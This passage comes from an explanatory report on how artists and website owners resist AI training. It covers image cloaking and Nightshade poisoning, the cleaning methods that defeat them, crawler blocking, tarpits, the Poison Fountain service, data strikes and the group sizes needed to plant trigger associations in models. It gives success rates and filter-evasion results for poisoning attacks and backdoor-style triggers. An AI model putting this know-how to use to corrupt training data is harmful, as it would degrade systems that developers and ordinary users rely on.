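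With 50 poisoned pictures for a concept, 70–80% of the results were wrong. In Stable Diffusion XL, the classifier measured a failure rate of 85% with 100 poisoned pictures and 96% with 200. Unpoisoned models failed less than 8% of the time. Some of the pictures that still counted as dogs were useless, including one with six legs. The poison also worked on models other than the one it was designed on, though the failure rate then ranged from 72% to 90%.

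The number of poisoned pictures was low partly because of the experiment's design. If "dog" is as common in an update of 100,000 pictures as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of the new pictures have captions that mention dogs, so there were about as many poisoned pictures as clean ones for dogs. The result is still striking because the models had already learned each concept from an average of nearly a million pictures.

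Poisoning a very large model while it is trained from scratch would take many more pictures. In the model the team trained this way, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept and closely related ones, at about 2% of that number. LAION-Aesthetic has about 624,000 pictures related to "dragon", which would imply some 12,500 poisoned ones. It has almost 20 million related to "portrait", which would imply nearly 400,000. These are rough estimates, because the team tested the ratio on a far smaller dataset, but they suggest that a well-organized group of fantasy artists could hope to corrupt "dragon" and that it would take a mass movement to corrupt "portrait".

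The damage also spreads to related words, so a company can't fix the problem by replacing "dog" with "puppy". The table shows Stable Diffusion XL's failure rate, as measured by the classifier, after the team poisoned one concept. It groups other concepts by how close they are to the poisoned one in the model's representation of language.

| Closeness to the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Failures with 100 poisoned pictures | Failures with 300 poisoned pictures |
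|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Very close | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| Close | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Some effects spread from one kind of concept to another. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled the images produced by requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy illustrator, but did not affect requests for Van Gogh's style.

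Poisoning many concepts at once can ruin a whole model. After the team poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, the model drew even unrelated things badly. Its score on a standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, compared with 0.26 for an image model from 2017 and 0.20 for random noise. The attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures. If the update also contained 100,000 clean ones, as in the main tests, about one picture in five was poisoned. A company is unlikely to collect such a high proportion by accident.

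Training on more clean pictures does not quickly repair the damage. After the team poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures and trained it on 200,000 additional clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. However, a company could go back to an earlier version of its model and lose only what it spent on the failed update.

The team also tried to defend the models against its own attack, without much success. Its best filters found 47% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Replacing all the captions with machine-written ones, as many developers now do, lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%. The captioning model still recognized a dog in the picture and wrote "dog", so the poisoned picture was still paired with that word.

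### Tests by other researchers

IMPRESS, the first method aimed specifically at removing Glaze's cloaks, appeared in 2023. The Chicago group tested it and reported in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that it had little effect except on work by famous historical artists whose styles the model had already learned.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) posed a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected pictures by five historical and five living artists with Glaze or a similar tool (Mist or Anti-DreamBooth). They then cleaned the pictures with ordinary image software, most of it older than the protections, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. Online workers compared each imitation with one from a model trained on unprotected pictures. They would have preferred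 the imitation made from protected pictures about half the time if the protection had made no difference, and almost never if it had worked perfectly.

With the best cleaning method, the median score was above 40% for all three tools. Living artists were no safer than historical ones, which answers the objection to IMPRESS. Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned their model with a standard program instead of the one the Glaze team used, and workers preferred the imitation from Glazed pictures 30% of the time. The researchers calculated that the Glaze team's results implied at most 10%.

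The Chicago researchers asked artists whether an imitation had failed. Hönig and colleagues asked online workers which of two pictures was better, partly because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part. Both judgments matter, because an artist may notice faults that a customer would miss, but the customer decides whether to pay her. Hönig and colleagues also report that imitations from protected pictures were as good as those from unprotected ones if the imitator tried four cleaning methods and kept the best result for each prompt. This overstates the weakness of the tools, because the imitator working from unprotected pictures got only one attempt.

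The Chicago group, known as the Glaze Project, confirmed that the cleaning method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It argued that the method also destroys detail the imitator wants to copy, especially in faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. Smooth, flat styles such as cartoons are more vulnerable. The group released version 2.1 to resist this attack.

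Nightshade's weakness is that its pictures can be detected. Anyone can run the program on a picture and compare the result with the original, and Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a detector on examples made this way. It recognized 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It could also remove the perturbations, and the same model worked on several protection tools. The perturbations are simpler than the pictures they alter, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to their regular structure, which software can learn even though people can't see it.

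The Nightshade team argued that companies would find it hard to filter billions of pictures. That argument is now much weaker, because developers already run every picture through several filters and removing Nightshade pictures as well would take little extra work.

Shawn Shan, the lead student on both Chicago projects, had anticipated this possibility in an interview with Keegan, in *Meet Nightshade*. If companies filter out the poisoned pictures, he said, "in some sense, we also win", because they remove data that artists did not want them to use. His point holds for large developers, who seldom need any one picture and will usually find it easier to discard a suspicious one than to clean it. It does not help an artist who uses Glaze, because someone who wants to imitate her needs her pictures in particular and so has a strong reason to clean them.

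Cleaning has also become easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) ran eight case studies covering watermarks, marks that help artists trace misuse, and protections against style imitation and deepfakes. They found that ordinary image generators could remove these protections without any special adaptation, and did better than specialized removal methods in the four case studies that included them. Larger and more advanced generators also did better than older ones, so each improvement in image generation gives imitators a better cleaning tool. The team tried and failed to design perturbations that would survive its method. Its user study of style imitation used Mist rather than Glaze, but the two tools work on similar principles.

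Protection also varies between pictures, so an artist can't tell from an average success rate whether a tool will protect her own. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protection methods, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks at nine strengths each. They counted an artwork as protected if at least about half of the imitations lost its style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork got the same treatment, 17.8% did not meet this standard by one measure of style, rising to 48.4% among the hardest quarter of the artworks. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

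Because of this pattern, a short trial on a picture can predict how well each method will protect it. Kang and colleagues built a program that runs this trial and picks the weakest treatment likely to work. It reduced the share of unprotected artworks from 17.8% to 3.8% without making the changes more visible on average. Strong cleaning remained a problem, and even the best single method at full strength protected only about half of the artworks against it. The program could warn artists beforehand which works were at risk. About a third of the artworks it flagged stayed protected, compared with about three-quarters of the rest.

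Researchers continue to propose stronger protections. *VOID* (2026) describes one that kept working after ordinary image processing and against an imitator who retrained the whole editing system. These results are encouraging, but the protection's designers ran the tests themselves, and Glaze also passed its designers' tests.

### Why updates do not help old pictures

Once an artist posts a protected picture, an imitator can take as long as he likes to defeat the protection. The perturbation has to survive every model and cleaning method that anyone might use on it, including those that do not exist yet, because the imitator can try one method after another until one works. If the artist applies a newer version of Glaze and replaces the picture on her website, the imitator may still have the old copy or find it in a web archive.

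Glaze has to optimize its changes for a particular feature extractor, and the imitator can choose a model that uses a different one. In the Glaze team's tests, the protection still worked more than 90% of the time when the extractors differed, but those tests did not also include a serious attempt to clean the pictures. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) treats cleaning a picture before editing it as the most realistic test of a protection.

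The Glaze Project rejects the conclusion that artists are better off without imperfect tools. It compares Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. The comparison is only partly right. A company can update its spam filter to stop new spam, and old spam no longer matters. But an update to Glaze can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded, and they can keep those copies until they find a way around the older protection.

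Temporary protection can still be useful. More than 81% of the artists in the Glaze team's survey said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their older styles. A cloak that holds for three years may protect such an artist for most of the time an imitation would hurt her. It is much less useful to a cartoonist who has drawn the same characters in the same way for decades.

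### What is known about current models

Most of these experiments used image models from 2022 and 2023. Kang and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in December 2022, and listed protections designed for newer systems, such as Flux and Qwen-Image, among their open questions. Those systems use a different kind of network, so the older results may not apply to them.

Pleimling and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about newer models. They used Flux and an OpenAI image model to clean protected pictures. A generator that can turn a protected picture into a usable clean copy has evidently captured what the picture looks like, so the perturbation cannot have interfered very much. This makes it more likely that fine-tuning Flux on Glazed pictures would work, but does not prove it.

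Imitators also have less need to fine-tune a model. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image mode that could produce pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli without fine-tuning. OpenAI later blocked some requests for the styles of living artists, according to the LightShed project's website. If a model can already imitate a style well, cloaking new pictures does little until its developer trains on them.

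Outsiders have no good way to tell whether Nightshade has damaged a commercial model. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, and they have little reason to announce that an update went wrong. Shan told Keegan in 2023 that it was unclear how seriously companies took the threat, since they said so little about it.

The tools have changed slowly. The Glaze Project website lists version 2.2 as the latest, and its announcement mentions support for new graphics cards. The last update the site describes as a response to an attack is version 2.1, from 2024.

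### Why artists use the tools anyway

Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, according to Shan and colleagues, and 2.3 million times by March 2024, according to VentureBeat. Nightshade reached 250,000 downloads in its first five days. The two programs together have more than 8.8 million downloads, according to the LightShed website. The number of users is probably lower, since people may download each new version, and users don't necessarily run the programs on every picture.

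The Glaze team's survey helps explain the interest. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had reduced or removed it, or expected to, because of AI imitation. More than half of that group thought doing so would seriously harm their careers. An illustrator who finds clients through her website cannot easily take the pictures down, and a lawsuit may last for years. Glaze is free and lets her act immediately, though it takes some computing time and slightly reduces image quality.

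Some artists also distrust the alternatives that companies offer, which, unlike a program that alters the picture itself, depend on a company's promise. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in the spring of 2024. One said that artists who opt out of AI training can't be certain the company will respect their choice. Another had seen fan-fiction writers add notes asking AI companies not to use their stories, but doubted the notes would stop anyone.

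One of the 15 liked data poisoning because he hoped it would make image generators produce stranger pictures, though he noted that most people used it to make datasets unusable. Only one of the artists earned a living mainly from art, so the interviews are better evidence of how people value control over their work than of lost income.

Shan described Nightshade to Keegan as a response to the power imbalance between artists and companies. If taking pictures without permission can damage a model, companies have a reason to negotiate. This deterrence depends on companies believing they cannot easily detect the poison. LightShed gives them good reason to think they can, at least for the version of Nightshade it was tested on. The most an artist can now reasonably expect from a large developer is that it will leave her pictures out of its training data.

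Hönig and colleagues worry that the tools harm artists by giving them a false sense of security. An artist who believes her pictures are safe may post work she would otherwise keep offline. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade "are still at risk". The Glaze Project responds that most artists understand that the contest is ongoing and will update their tools as needed. It has also said repeatedly, including on its download page, that Glaze is not a permanent solution.

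Which side is right depends on what an artist would do without the tool. Someone who would post her pictures anyway loses almost nothing by cloaking them, and may discourage a casual imitator who doesn't bother to clean them. Someone who posts only because she trusts Glaze could end up worse off, since she can't recall the pictures later. The survey suggests this second group may be large, because so many artists were thinking of taking work offline. A warning like the one Kang and colleagues designed would help them more than a general disclaimer, since it would identify the pictures most at risk before an artist posts them.

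One artist whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed has stopped posting art online and shares it only in person. That protects new work better than any perturbation can, but it keeps the work from most people who might want to see or buy it.

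## Blocking, trapping and poisoning web crawlers

Artists who need clients to find their work have to leave it online, but anyone who runs their own website, including artists, newspapers, open-source projects and bloggers, can try to control which programs copy it. They can ask crawlers to stay away, refuse to send them pages, trap them in a maze of nonsense pages, or feed them text and code meant to damage a model.

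Some website owners mainly want to save money, since they pay for the bandwidth that crawlers use. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic to 36 Duke University websites for 40 days. Two crawlers, Apple's Applebot and a Chinese search engine's YisouSpider, made almost a third of all visits.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

The mildest measure is robots.txt, a text file that specifies which crawlers may visit which pages of a website. Website owners have used it since 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. The file takes the owner a few minutes to set up and places no burden on crawlers, but a crawler that ignores it still receives every page it requests.

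Suppose the illustrator who drew the heron wants people to find her through Google but doesn't want OpenAI to train on her drawings. In her file, she can allow Google's search crawler and ban GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. She should also ban CCBot, which fills Common Crawl's archive, and any other training crawler she has heard of. She could instead ban every crawler she doesn't name, but then she would have to notice whenever a useful new one appeared.

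Most popular sites don't ban these crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) checked 10,000 of them and could read the file on 6,368. Of these, 16.8% banned GPTBot and 17.8% banned CCBot, but only 6.7% banned the crawler that finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. Owners have a commercial reason to allow search crawlers, because blocking them makes a site invisible in AI search, as Petrosyan (2026) points out in *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents*.

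AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites banned GPTBot, but later corrected the figure because it had counted sites that refused to serve their robots.txt file. The standard allows crawlers to assume there are no restrictions when they cannot get the file, so blocking access to it does not, in effect, ask them to stay away.

Kim and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey the file by putting three increasingly strict versions of it on one busy Duke website for two weeks each. The first set a 30-second wait between pages, the second allowed crawlers into only one part of the site, and the third banned them from all of it. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, including Google's. Average compliance fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full ban. The table shows how often some well-known bots complied.

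| Bot and operator | 30-second delay | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Unlike ByteDance, Apple had promised to obey the file. Some of the disobedience may come from impostors, because any bot can call itself Applebot. Some bots may also have missed the new rules, since 15 of the 47 bots in the full-ban test never requested the file. The averages could also understate compliance, because the team left out bots that made fewer than five visits under any version, and these might include crawlers that obeyed by staying away.

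Some bots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, fetch a page when a chatbot's user asks about it. *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (Darth Sahara, August 2026) reported that the bot had bypassed robots.txt on 54% of the pages checked on European sites. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the file may not apply to this bot, according to *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026). Such a bot is arguably more like a browser than a crawler, because a person asked for the page, but the website's owner may still lose a visit.

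Other companies' bots seem to do this less. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining robots.txt* that 15% of AI fetchers in Europe ignored the file. A site owner can therefore expect some of the best-known training crawlers to respect a full ban, but not every bot that reads her pages for a chatbot. The evidence for the training crawlers comes from a single site in 2025.

### Refusing to send the page

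Many website owners block crawlers through a company such as Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between sites and their visitors. When a bot requests a page, Cloudflare compares its name, network address and behaviour with those of known crawlers. To block the bot, it returns an error or a test instead of the page. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA research centre in Germany, reports that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

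Blocking only makes a crawler's requests fail. The website saves bandwidth, but its visitors may have to pass more tests to prove they are human, and AI can now solve many of those tests. The main difficulty is recognizing disguised crawlers. An operator can give a crawler a false name or move it to a new network address when the website's owner blocks the old one. The operator can also use a headless browser, an ordinary web browser that runs without a visible window and loads pages much as a person's browser would. Headless browsers were the fourth most common type of bot in the Duke data, and only 1% of their requests complied with the full ban.

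### The scraping of Cara

In August 2026 three people, one after another, got past the defences of Cara, a social platform for artists who don't want AI companies to train on their work. The photographer Jingna Zhang founded it in 2023 and pays for it herself, and volunteers help run it. It has 1.5 million registered users. Cara had a robots.txt file and measures against bots, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026). It also used "NoAI" tags to tell scrapers not to take its images, according to Nanda's *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (2026).

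A Reddit user called Heft copied more than 12 million images, about 12 terabytes, in what he called a "fun project". He said the copying cost him less than $10, while according to Nanda it cost Cara's founder a few thousand dollars in server fees. Heft later apologized and deleted the images.

By then someone had copied him. *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* (林, 2026) reports that the first dataset appeared on 13 August, that a second person collected about 9 million links to images on Cara two days later, and that on 22 August a third took about 123,000 images along with users' names, locations and comments. The second dataset appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Hugging Face declined to remove it because it held only links to public pages and no copies of the art. That difference matters little to the artists, since anyone can use the links to download the pictures.

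The 12 million images are more than enough to fine-tune an existing image model, but far fewer than the roughly 104 million that the MONET team used to train one from scratch. PetaPixel doubted that the images would be much use, but it overstated the number needed to train from scratch, which it put in the billions.

The incident shows that a hobbyist with rented computing power may ignore a published request. Unlike a large company, a hobbyist may have no reputation to protect and no lawyers who worry about evidence of bad faith. Nanda reports that the second scraper had never scraped a website before and used generative AI to do it. The number of people able to scrape websites is therefore probably growing.

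The law may not help much either, because US law is unsettled and guidelines that Singapore issued in July 2026 allow AI developers to scrape public pages without consent. They call for more care with personal data behind a paywall or registration page. A login page would therefore protect an artist more than a tag, but it would turn away people who might commission her.

Heft is now working with Cara's founder on Lantern, a tool that will store a fingerprint of each artwork, look for matches in newly published datasets and tell the artist where it found them. It won't be able to search the private datasets of AI companies.

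### Endless mazes

Some website owners prefer trapping crawlers to blocking them. Nepenthes, a tarpit that a developer released in January 2025, answers each of a crawler's requests with a page of nonsense and links to more such pages. It sends the pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting. It generates the text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tended to follow the previous ones in some sample text, so the phrases sound natural even though the page is meaningless.

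Iocaine, another tarpit from the same month, runs in front of an existing website and sends generated pages to visitors it identifies as crawlers. These pages contain titles, links and strings of words, but no actual article.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by sending their own crawler into a copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary website with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each page it fetched added more than four new addresses to its list. When it reached the team's limit of 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses to visit.

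A crawler in a tarpit stops only when it reaches a limit set by its operator. Large operators need such limits anyway, because ordinary online calendars and shop filters can also generate endless addresses. A crawler that stops after 1,500 small pages has lost very little. The website has to generate and send all of those pages, so a tarpit can increase the traffic its owner wanted to reduce.

Tarpits also share the main weakness of blocking. The software has to recognize a crawler before it can divert it, so a disguised crawler gets the real page. A site that mistakenly traps a search engine's crawler may disappear from that engine's results.

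### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service that became widely known in January 2026, want to damage AI models themselves. Website owners set their servers to pass crawlers' requests to the service, which generates a new document for each request. The document looks like ordinary technical writing or code but contains errors. Fetching it uses almost none of the crawler's resources, and it does harm only if it later enters a training dataset and changes what a model learns.

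The website owner also needs few resources, because the service generates the text. But she lets the developer, a stranger, decide what appears at her web address. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating website without any action by the owners.

Poison Fountain's website cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Futurism reported. Payment would not satisfy the people who run it, whereas a newspaper that blocks GPTBot might lift the block for a licence fee, and Nightshade's designers hoped to make companies negotiate with artists. One Poison Fountain supporter told The Register, a technology news site, that "what's left is weapons". SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative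 aims to disrupt AI training data* describes the supporters' reasoning that regulation may not be enough because the technology has already spread so widely.

That person asked for anonymity and works for a major US technology company involved in AI, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which reproduces part of The Register's article. The same person said that other members work for major US AI companies. The claim that insiders run Poison Fountain therefore rests on one anonymous person's account. On Reddit, the project looks like mostly one developer's work. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts in the forum devoted to it.

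The project was inspired by an October 2025 paper by Anthropic and others, which found that as few as 250 documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Making a model worse in general is a different and probably harder task.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. For example, if a website feeds false text to crawlers and treats the bot that fetches pages for a chatbot as one of them, the chatbot could repeat that text to an ordinary user in its next answer.

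### How much of the resistance is poisoning

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, published in November 2026, is the first study to follow these tools from the forums that promote them to the datasets they might reach. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, made between November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen communities oppose AI, four support it, two host debates between the sides, and four discuss AI in general.

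The team searched the posts for 46 known tools and actions, then used a language model to read the 23,913 matches. The model identified 3,312 posts about an anti-AI action. These posts propose, announce, ask about or seriously discuss doing something, so the figure is not a count of actions people took. In a separate check of whole discussion threads about nine of the tools, only 57 threads contained a claim that someone had used one.

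Only 151 of the 3,312 posts (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. That count leaves out most posts about Nightshade, which the team grouped with Glaze as "image cloaking" because both programs alter pictures. Nightshade had 465 mentions, compared with 64 for Poison Fountain, and counting all the Nightshade posts as poisoning would raise the share to at most about 19%. The search also missed most actions that involve no named tool, such as opting out of training, so both percentages may be too high as a share of everything people discussed.

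Image cloaking was the most common type of action in the communities devoted to the conflict, while in general communities it was detecting AI-written text, often in schoolwork. Even in anti-AI communities, nearly half of the threads announcing a new tool included doubts about it.

The study also used a language model to identify toxic posts, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. The model rated 30.0% of posts in the 21 partisan and debating communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. Two-thirds of the toxic posts in pro-AI communities attacked people who oppose AI, and nearly half of those in anti-AI communities attacked people who support it. The people who discussed tools were mostly not the ones posting insults. Among people who were equally active in the same community, those who posted about anti-AI actions were less likely than others to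 post something toxic.

### Whether the poison passes the filters

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, and three researchers checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect in 219 (68.0%), so almost a third of the supposed poison had no error they could identify. Broken logic was the most common fault. One program did the opposite of what it should in two cases, and a news item described a baseball game involving the nonexistent "Fort Worth Astros".

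The researchers then ran the output through public curation pipelines, the sequences of filters that turn raw pages into training data. A widely used pipeline for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. The filters barely changed the proportion of defective programs, which was 66.5% before and 65.2% after. Most of Poison Fountain's files passed because they look like proper code, and the filters do not check whether a program works.

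This pipeline takes its code from GitHub, not from web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if someone puts the poisoned code on GitHub. The result doesn't show that anyone has done so.

Less of Poison Fountain's prose than of its code got through filtering. Three public text pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the prose. Two of the three still kept a larger share of it than of unfiltered web pages, of which the pipelines kept between 0.2% and 15.3%. Much of that difference is because most of the unfiltered pages were not in English. The pipelines rejected Poison Fountain's text mainly because of its format, and never because it was false. They also rejected a great deal of genuine technical documentation because of its format.

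Nonsense from the first two tarpits mostly failed to pass the pipelines, with survival rates from 0% to 6.7%. However, pages from a third tarpit, which a blogger had built, passed two of the three pipelines more than 60% of the time. The text was equally meaningless, and the team traced the difference to the pages' layout.

A developer may not be able to rely on a language model to find the errors instead. When the researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers, the models' agreement with the checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three checkers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

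### What the crawlers have collected

AI companies do not publish what their crawlers store, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, which publishes what it collects. They found eight web addresses on Reddit where people said a tarpit or poisoning service was running. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct generated documents from three of these addresses: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

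The tools' developers run all three sites. One of the eight addresses was an independent website using Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The study therefore found no poison that had reached the archive through a volunteer's website, which is how the project is supposed to spread. The archive holds more than those 564 documents, since the team separately found another 4,353 on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but the total is still tiny beside the billions of pages in Common Crawl.

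Not every archived page ends up in a training dataset, so the researchers checked for these pages in part of FineWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl's pages. Among more than 443 million documents they found one page from the Nepenthes maze, with phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". Common Crawl had captured 36 of the maze's pages in the months they searched, and from their tests they had predicted that about one would reach the dataset. They could not have found Poison Fountain, because the version of FineWeb they searched ends in June 2025, before the service existed.

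The team did not train a model on this material, so the study does not show whether Poison Fountain's errors would make a model worse at writing code. The team also did not test any company's private pipeline. A company that runs code before training on it, or excludes websites known to serve poison, could remove much of what the public filters kept.

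## How many people or documents it takes to change a model

About 250 documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Yet when 30% of the users of a film website withdraw their data, its recommendations hardly change. Withdrawing data has little effect because it largely repeats what other users have supplied, while the 250 documents add something that no other data contradicts.

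### Withholding data

In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against a film recommendation system, using a public dataset of one million ratings by 6,040 people. In each simulation a random group deleted its ratings, and the researchers retrained the system without them. The strikers kept using the site, which no longer had their ratings and so ranked films for them by average rating. The researchers also simulated boycotts, in which participants both deleted their ratings and left the site.

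The researchers held back some ratings to score the system. If a user liked 20 of the held-back films, the researchers counted how many were in the system's top 20 for that user. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4% of the films people liked. A strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%, while a boycott by 30% reduced it to 53.9%, mainly because people who have left a site can't receive recommendations from it.

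Ranking films by average rating, without personal data, would still find about 76%. The strike therefore removed roughly half of what personalization added. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reported this as a 50% cut in the system's accuracy, which would be a far larger effect. The strike could still be expensive, since Netflix has valued its personalized recommendations at about $1 billion in revenue.

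Strikes did less damage to a system with more data. With 20 million ratings, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit of personalization, and most of that loss fell on the strikers. Other users lost 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset.

Extra data has diminishing returns because most of it repeats what a model has already learned. Suppose a site estimates a film's average rating, and individual ratings typically differ from the average by one star. The typical error in the estimate is one star divided by the square root of the number of ratings. With 100 ratings, the error is 0.1 stars, and it rises to 0.12 if 30 people withdraw. With 10,000 ratings, the error is 0.01 stars, and 30 withdrawals raise it by less than 0.00002.

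A language model is more complicated than an average, but it is also trained on much more data. If 10,000 novelists each withdrew five books of 130,000 tokens, they would remove 6.5 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the nearly six trillion the Allen Institute used to train Olmo 3.

A small group has more influence when few others can supply the same data. Vincent, Hecht and Sen also simulated strikes by half the members of groups with something in common. When half the horror fans went on strike, the system's accuracy fell about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for everyone else. Both drops were tiny (0.24% and 0.03%), but they suggest how a strike could succeed in one area without affecting the whole system. They mention language groups as a possible extreme case. If most of the people who write online in a minority language took their pages down, a model might get noticeably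 worse in that language without English speakers noticing any change.

Such a strike mainly hurts people like the strikers, which could discourage them from joining. Speakers of a minority language, for example, may already have few good tools and not want to lose another.

Recent events are another exception, because no archive contains them yet. If the only reporter at a council meeting withholds her article, a company can't replace it with last year's coverage. Rare expertise gives similar leverage, as Vincent argues. Without specialists to judge a model's answers, a company may not know whether the model is good enough to sell in their field.

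### Teaching a model a chosen association

People can also coordinate what they add to a dataset. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large a group must be to make a model connect a chosen signal with a chosen answer.

Suppose a job platform trains a model to predict freelancers' skills from their résumés. A group of freelancers agrees to add an unusual character to their résumés and to list themselves as database administrators. The group succeeds if the model then predicts "database administrator" for any résumé that contains the character.

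In the version of the paper corrected in 2024, the group's success rate is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

where:

- S(α) is the chance that a randomly chosen résumé gets the chosen label once someone adds the signal to it
- α is the group's share of the people whose data the company trains on
- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal
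- Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the chosen one among ordinary résumés with the signal, and is at most 1
- ε measures how far the model is from an optimal one, which always picks the likeliest label given its training data

With an optimal model (ε = 0), the largest possible gap (Δ = 1) and a signal that appears in one ordinary résumé in a thousand (ξ = 0.001), the formula becomes 1 − 0.001 × (1 − α)/α. For 90% success, (1 − α)/α has to be 100, so α is 1/101, or about 1%.

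On a platform with 10,000 freelancers, that is 99 people. About ten of the other 9,901 will have the character in their résumés by chance, so the group outnumbers them ten to one. The thousands of résumés without the character don't matter, because the model can't learn what the character means from them.

The table gives the share that guarantees success under other assumptions, keeping Δ at 1. A smaller group may still succeed, because the formula allows for the worst case.

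| Ordinary résumés with the signal (ξ) | Distance from optimal (ε) | Success wanted | Share needed (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 99% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 0 | 90% | 9.1% |

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on real résumés from a freelance platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times on 25,000 résumés, varying how many the group controlled. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the total, was consistently enough to control the model's predictions for résumés with the signal.

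The group did much worse when it could change the text of résumés but not their labels. Only people who already had the target skill could then help, and the group needed about 10% of them, or between 1% and 5% of all the résumés, depending on the skill. Even then, the model included the skill in its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. On many platforms the company assigns the labels, so changing only the text may be the more realistic case. Language models are different because they learn to predict the next token, so whoever writes a document supplies both the signal and the words that follow it, which serve as the label.

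A group needs many more people to change how a model treats everyone than to change how it treats only people who use a signal. Hardt and colleagues give the example of video creators who don't want a video's length to affect its ranking. If knowing the length changes the probability of a prediction by an average of five percentage points, their theory guarantees 90% success only if at least half of all users take part, even with an optimal model.

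People may also prefer to let others do the work. In a simple model that Hardt and colleagues describe, members give up something to join, and people who stay out still get part of the benefit. If full success is worth 1 to each member, joining means giving up 0.1, and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, a person is better off joining only once the group's success rate is above 50%. Organizers therefore have to persuade people to join early, when those people would be better off staying out.

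### Rival groups and other complications

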